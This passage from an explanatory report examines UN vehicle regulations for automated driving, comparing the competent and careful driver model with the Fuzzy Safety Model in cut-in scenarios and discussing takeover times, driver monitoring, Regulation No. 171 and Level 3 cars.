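3. It brakes only if the time to collision is less than 2 seconds.
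4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

The total delay of 1.15 seconds is almost the same as the 1.14-second average for California's test drivers.

Suppose the automated car is doing 100 km/h and a car in the next lane is doing 70, so the gap closes at 8.3 metres per second. During the model's 1.15-second delay, the gap shrinks by 9.6 metres. While the braking builds up, it shrinks by another 4.5 metres and the closing speed falls to 6.1 m/s. Full braking removes the rest of the closing speed over

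6.1²/(2 × 7.6) ≈ 2.4 m.

The model therefore needs a gap of about 16.5 metres when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. If the gap is smaller, the model crashes and the cut-in counts as unpreventable.

The other car's sideways speed makes a large difference. In the table, the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the cars are 1.8 metres wide, and the other car is 12 metres ahead when its front wheel reaches the line.

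| | Slow cut-in (0.5 m/s sideways) | Quick cut-in (1.5 m/s sideways) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the model begins to perceive the risk | 19.9 m | 14.6 m |
| Gap when the model begins to brake | 10.3 m | 5.1 m |
| Result | Avoids the crash with 3.4 m to spare | Hits the other car at a closing speed of about 19 km/h |

The annex's alternative, the Fuzzy Safety Model, would avoid both crashes. It predicts whether a vehicle moving sideways will enter the automated car's path before the car has passed it. If so, the model begins to brake after 0.75 seconds, at up to 4 m/s² for a moderate risk and up to 6 m/s² for a serious one. In the quick cut-in, it would respond as soon as the other car began to move across and start braking about 0.65 seconds before the competent and careful driver model. So the same cut-in is preventable under only one of the two models, and the regulation allows manufacturers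 to take guidance from either.

A formula in the main text sets a firmer requirement. The car must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in at a constant speed if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is more than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The time to collision is the value when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the line. At 8.3 m/s the limit comes to 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. In the quick cut-in the gap at that point is 10.3 metres, so the automated car must avoid a crash that the competent and careful driver model could not. In the slow one, it is down to 7.0 metres if the automated car hasn't braked yet, so the formula doesn't apply, and the two models serve as guidance instead.

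### The models against 38 real near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers. They used 38 near-crashes from a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, another vehicle cut in and the driver braked to avoid it. The researchers reconstructed the vehicles' movements from video, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's.

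| | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Near-crashes in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the human driver | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference from the human driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash. The real drivers prevented all 24, but the competent and careful driver model failed to prevent three of them, or an eighth. In all three, a vehicle was moving sideways relatively fast, as in the quick cut-in above. A fixed delay describes drivers poorly here, because people respond sooner when the danger is more urgent.

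The comparison slightly favours the human drivers. The sample contained only near-crashes, so every driver in it had avoided a crash. It also excluded events in which distraction played a part or the driver steered instead of braking. Olleja and colleagues timed the human response from the first deceleration of 0.2 m/s², which lifting a foot off the accelerator could produce, so some of the half-second difference may come from drivers who eased off before they braked.

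The evidence against the model holds despite these problems. The researchers drew their sample from 685 cut-in events, only 3 of which were crashes, so leaving crashes out can't have changed the results much. Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were probably no safer than average. A model of a careful driver should do at least as well as they did.

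The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite weakness, because it can brake too early or unnecessarily. In five of the near-crashes it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and once it responded to a vehicle two lanes away. In an earlier test by Mattas and colleagues on everyday motorway traffic, it often reacted to vehicles that never left their lane. Using it as the standard could mean blaming an automated car for a crash that no human would have avoided. The competent and careful driver model could lead to a more worrying mistake, which is excusing a crash that an ordinary driver would have prevented.

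The regulation also reduces its scenarios to a set of parameters. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examined the effect of this by running the driver models on scenarios recorded in real traffic and on simplified versions of the same scenarios. It found that simplifying a scenario can change the result, by an amount that depends on the type of scenario, the driver model and the test criteria. Simplification could therefore switch a borderline cut-in from preventable to unpreventable.

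### Is ten seconds enough?

Ten seconds is longer than nearly all the takeover times in the experiments. Even among the older readers in Li's experiment, only about one in eighty would take longer than that, by the log-normal estimate used earlier.

The better argument for the rule is that a driver who takes longer than ten seconds should still avoid serious harm. When the time runs out, the car starts controlled braking, whereas in most experiments the time budget ended in a collision. If a driver at 130 km/h responds only after 12 seconds, the car has been braking for two seconds with its hazard lights on and has slowed to about 101 km/h. Ten seconds is also a minimum, so a manufacturer that accepts Liang and colleagues' case for adaptive time budgets could give a slow driver longer.

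An automatic stop can also be dangerous, because a car that can't reach the hard shoulder may end up stationary in a motorway lane. In both BlueCruise crashes, stationary cars were hit at night. Faster systems must be able to change lanes, which reduces this risk, but only when the next lane is free.

The case against the rule is that drivers who respond quickly can take over before they understand the traffic around them. The car waits up to ten seconds for a response, but the driver isn't guaranteed that much time to prepare. In the Munich experiment, drivers given 7 seconds of warning had looked at the road and touched the wheel within 1.8 seconds on average. Someone who did the same in a car built to Regulation No. 157 could be in control more than eight seconds before the automatic stop was due. After 1.8 seconds, Lu and colleagues' attentive viewers had not yet worked out which lanes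 the other cars were in.

The regulation is much stricter about how the car monitors traffic than about whether the driver is paying attention. Before an ordinary lane change, even if the car detects nothing approaching in the next lane, it must allow for a vehicle just beyond the range of its rear sensors, coming up at 30 km/h over the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The driver who takes over only has to hold the wheel and appear attentive. A preoccupied driver can pass that test, and the people doing a memory task in Radlmayr's experiment probably would have.

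It would be hard to write a better test into the rule. Making the car keep control until the driver had checked the mirrors would conflict with the driver's right under the regulation to override the system at any time, which drivers need when they spot something the car has missed. It would be more practical for the car to request a takeover earlier whenever it can. The rule already comes close to this for planned events, since a car at 130 km/h has to make its request about 14.5 seconds ahead. On the Volvo test track, drivers with 18 seconds of warning made gentler manoeuvres than those with 9.

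Shutting off the car's screens when a takeover request begins is sensible, but the driver may still be holding a phone or a magazine, and holding something is one of the better-established causes of slow takeovers.

Records from these cars could eventually show how owners behave. The car must log each takeover request, the reason for it and how the driver switched the automation off. But the timestamps need only be accurate to within a second, so the records will be more useful for identifying drivers who failed to respond than for distinguishing a 2-second takeover from a 3-second one.

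### Regulation No. 171: no request to wait for

Regulation No. 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which the United Nations text classes as Level 2. Because the driver has to intervene without being asked, attention warnings serve a different purpose from a takeover request. They prompt the driver to watch the road again, and they may come when there is no hazard or fail to come when there is one.

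In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that would let such cars start manoeuvres like overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to the European Transport Safety Council's statement *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Drivers could take both hands off the wheel on motorways, but would have to keep their hands on the wheel on other roads, including city streets. The council called the technology "risky".

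The working party sent the draft to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum for a vote in June 2026. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Norway's representative welcomed the draft's stronger driver-monitoring provisions but objected that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring these systems too close to automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a separate proposal to revise how cars detect that a driver has disengaged and what counts as visual engagement.

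Norway's objection has some force. A car centred in a 3.5-metre lane and moving sideways at 0.5 m/s reaches the line in 1.7 seconds. If the car has failed to detect a motorcycle in the next lane, the driver has to check the mirror, realise the car has missed it, and get both hands back on the wheel. Drivers in Level 2 experiments took an average of 2.14 seconds to take over. An indicator that flashes for a few seconds beforehand would help, provided the driver treats it as a reason to check the mirror and not as a sign that the car has already checked the lane.

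Going by the Ingolstadt and Volvo experiments, the stronger driver monitoring may matter more than whether the hands are on the wheel.

### Level 3 cars and the newer UN rules

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a system approved under Regulation No. 157, in Germany in 2022. BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in 2024. Both were limited to 60 km/h at launch, which made the handover easier because a car at that speed travels 167 metres in ten seconds, compared with 361 metres at 130 km/h. Britain keeps its own list of vehicles that count as self-driving there, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

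The UN has also been working on a regulation for automated driving systems that covers more than lane keeping on motorways. It keeps the competent and careful driver as the minimum standard of safety, but as a general concept instead of a fixed set of reaction times. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would not favour any method of applying that standard in advance. Manufacturers could choose one method or combine several, as long as they explain their choice.

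The competent and careful driver model's performance in real near-crashes is a good reason not to write its 1.15-second delay into another regulation. But the approval authority would then have to judge each manufacturer's definition of a careful driver, and manufacturers have an interest in choosing one that their cars can beat.
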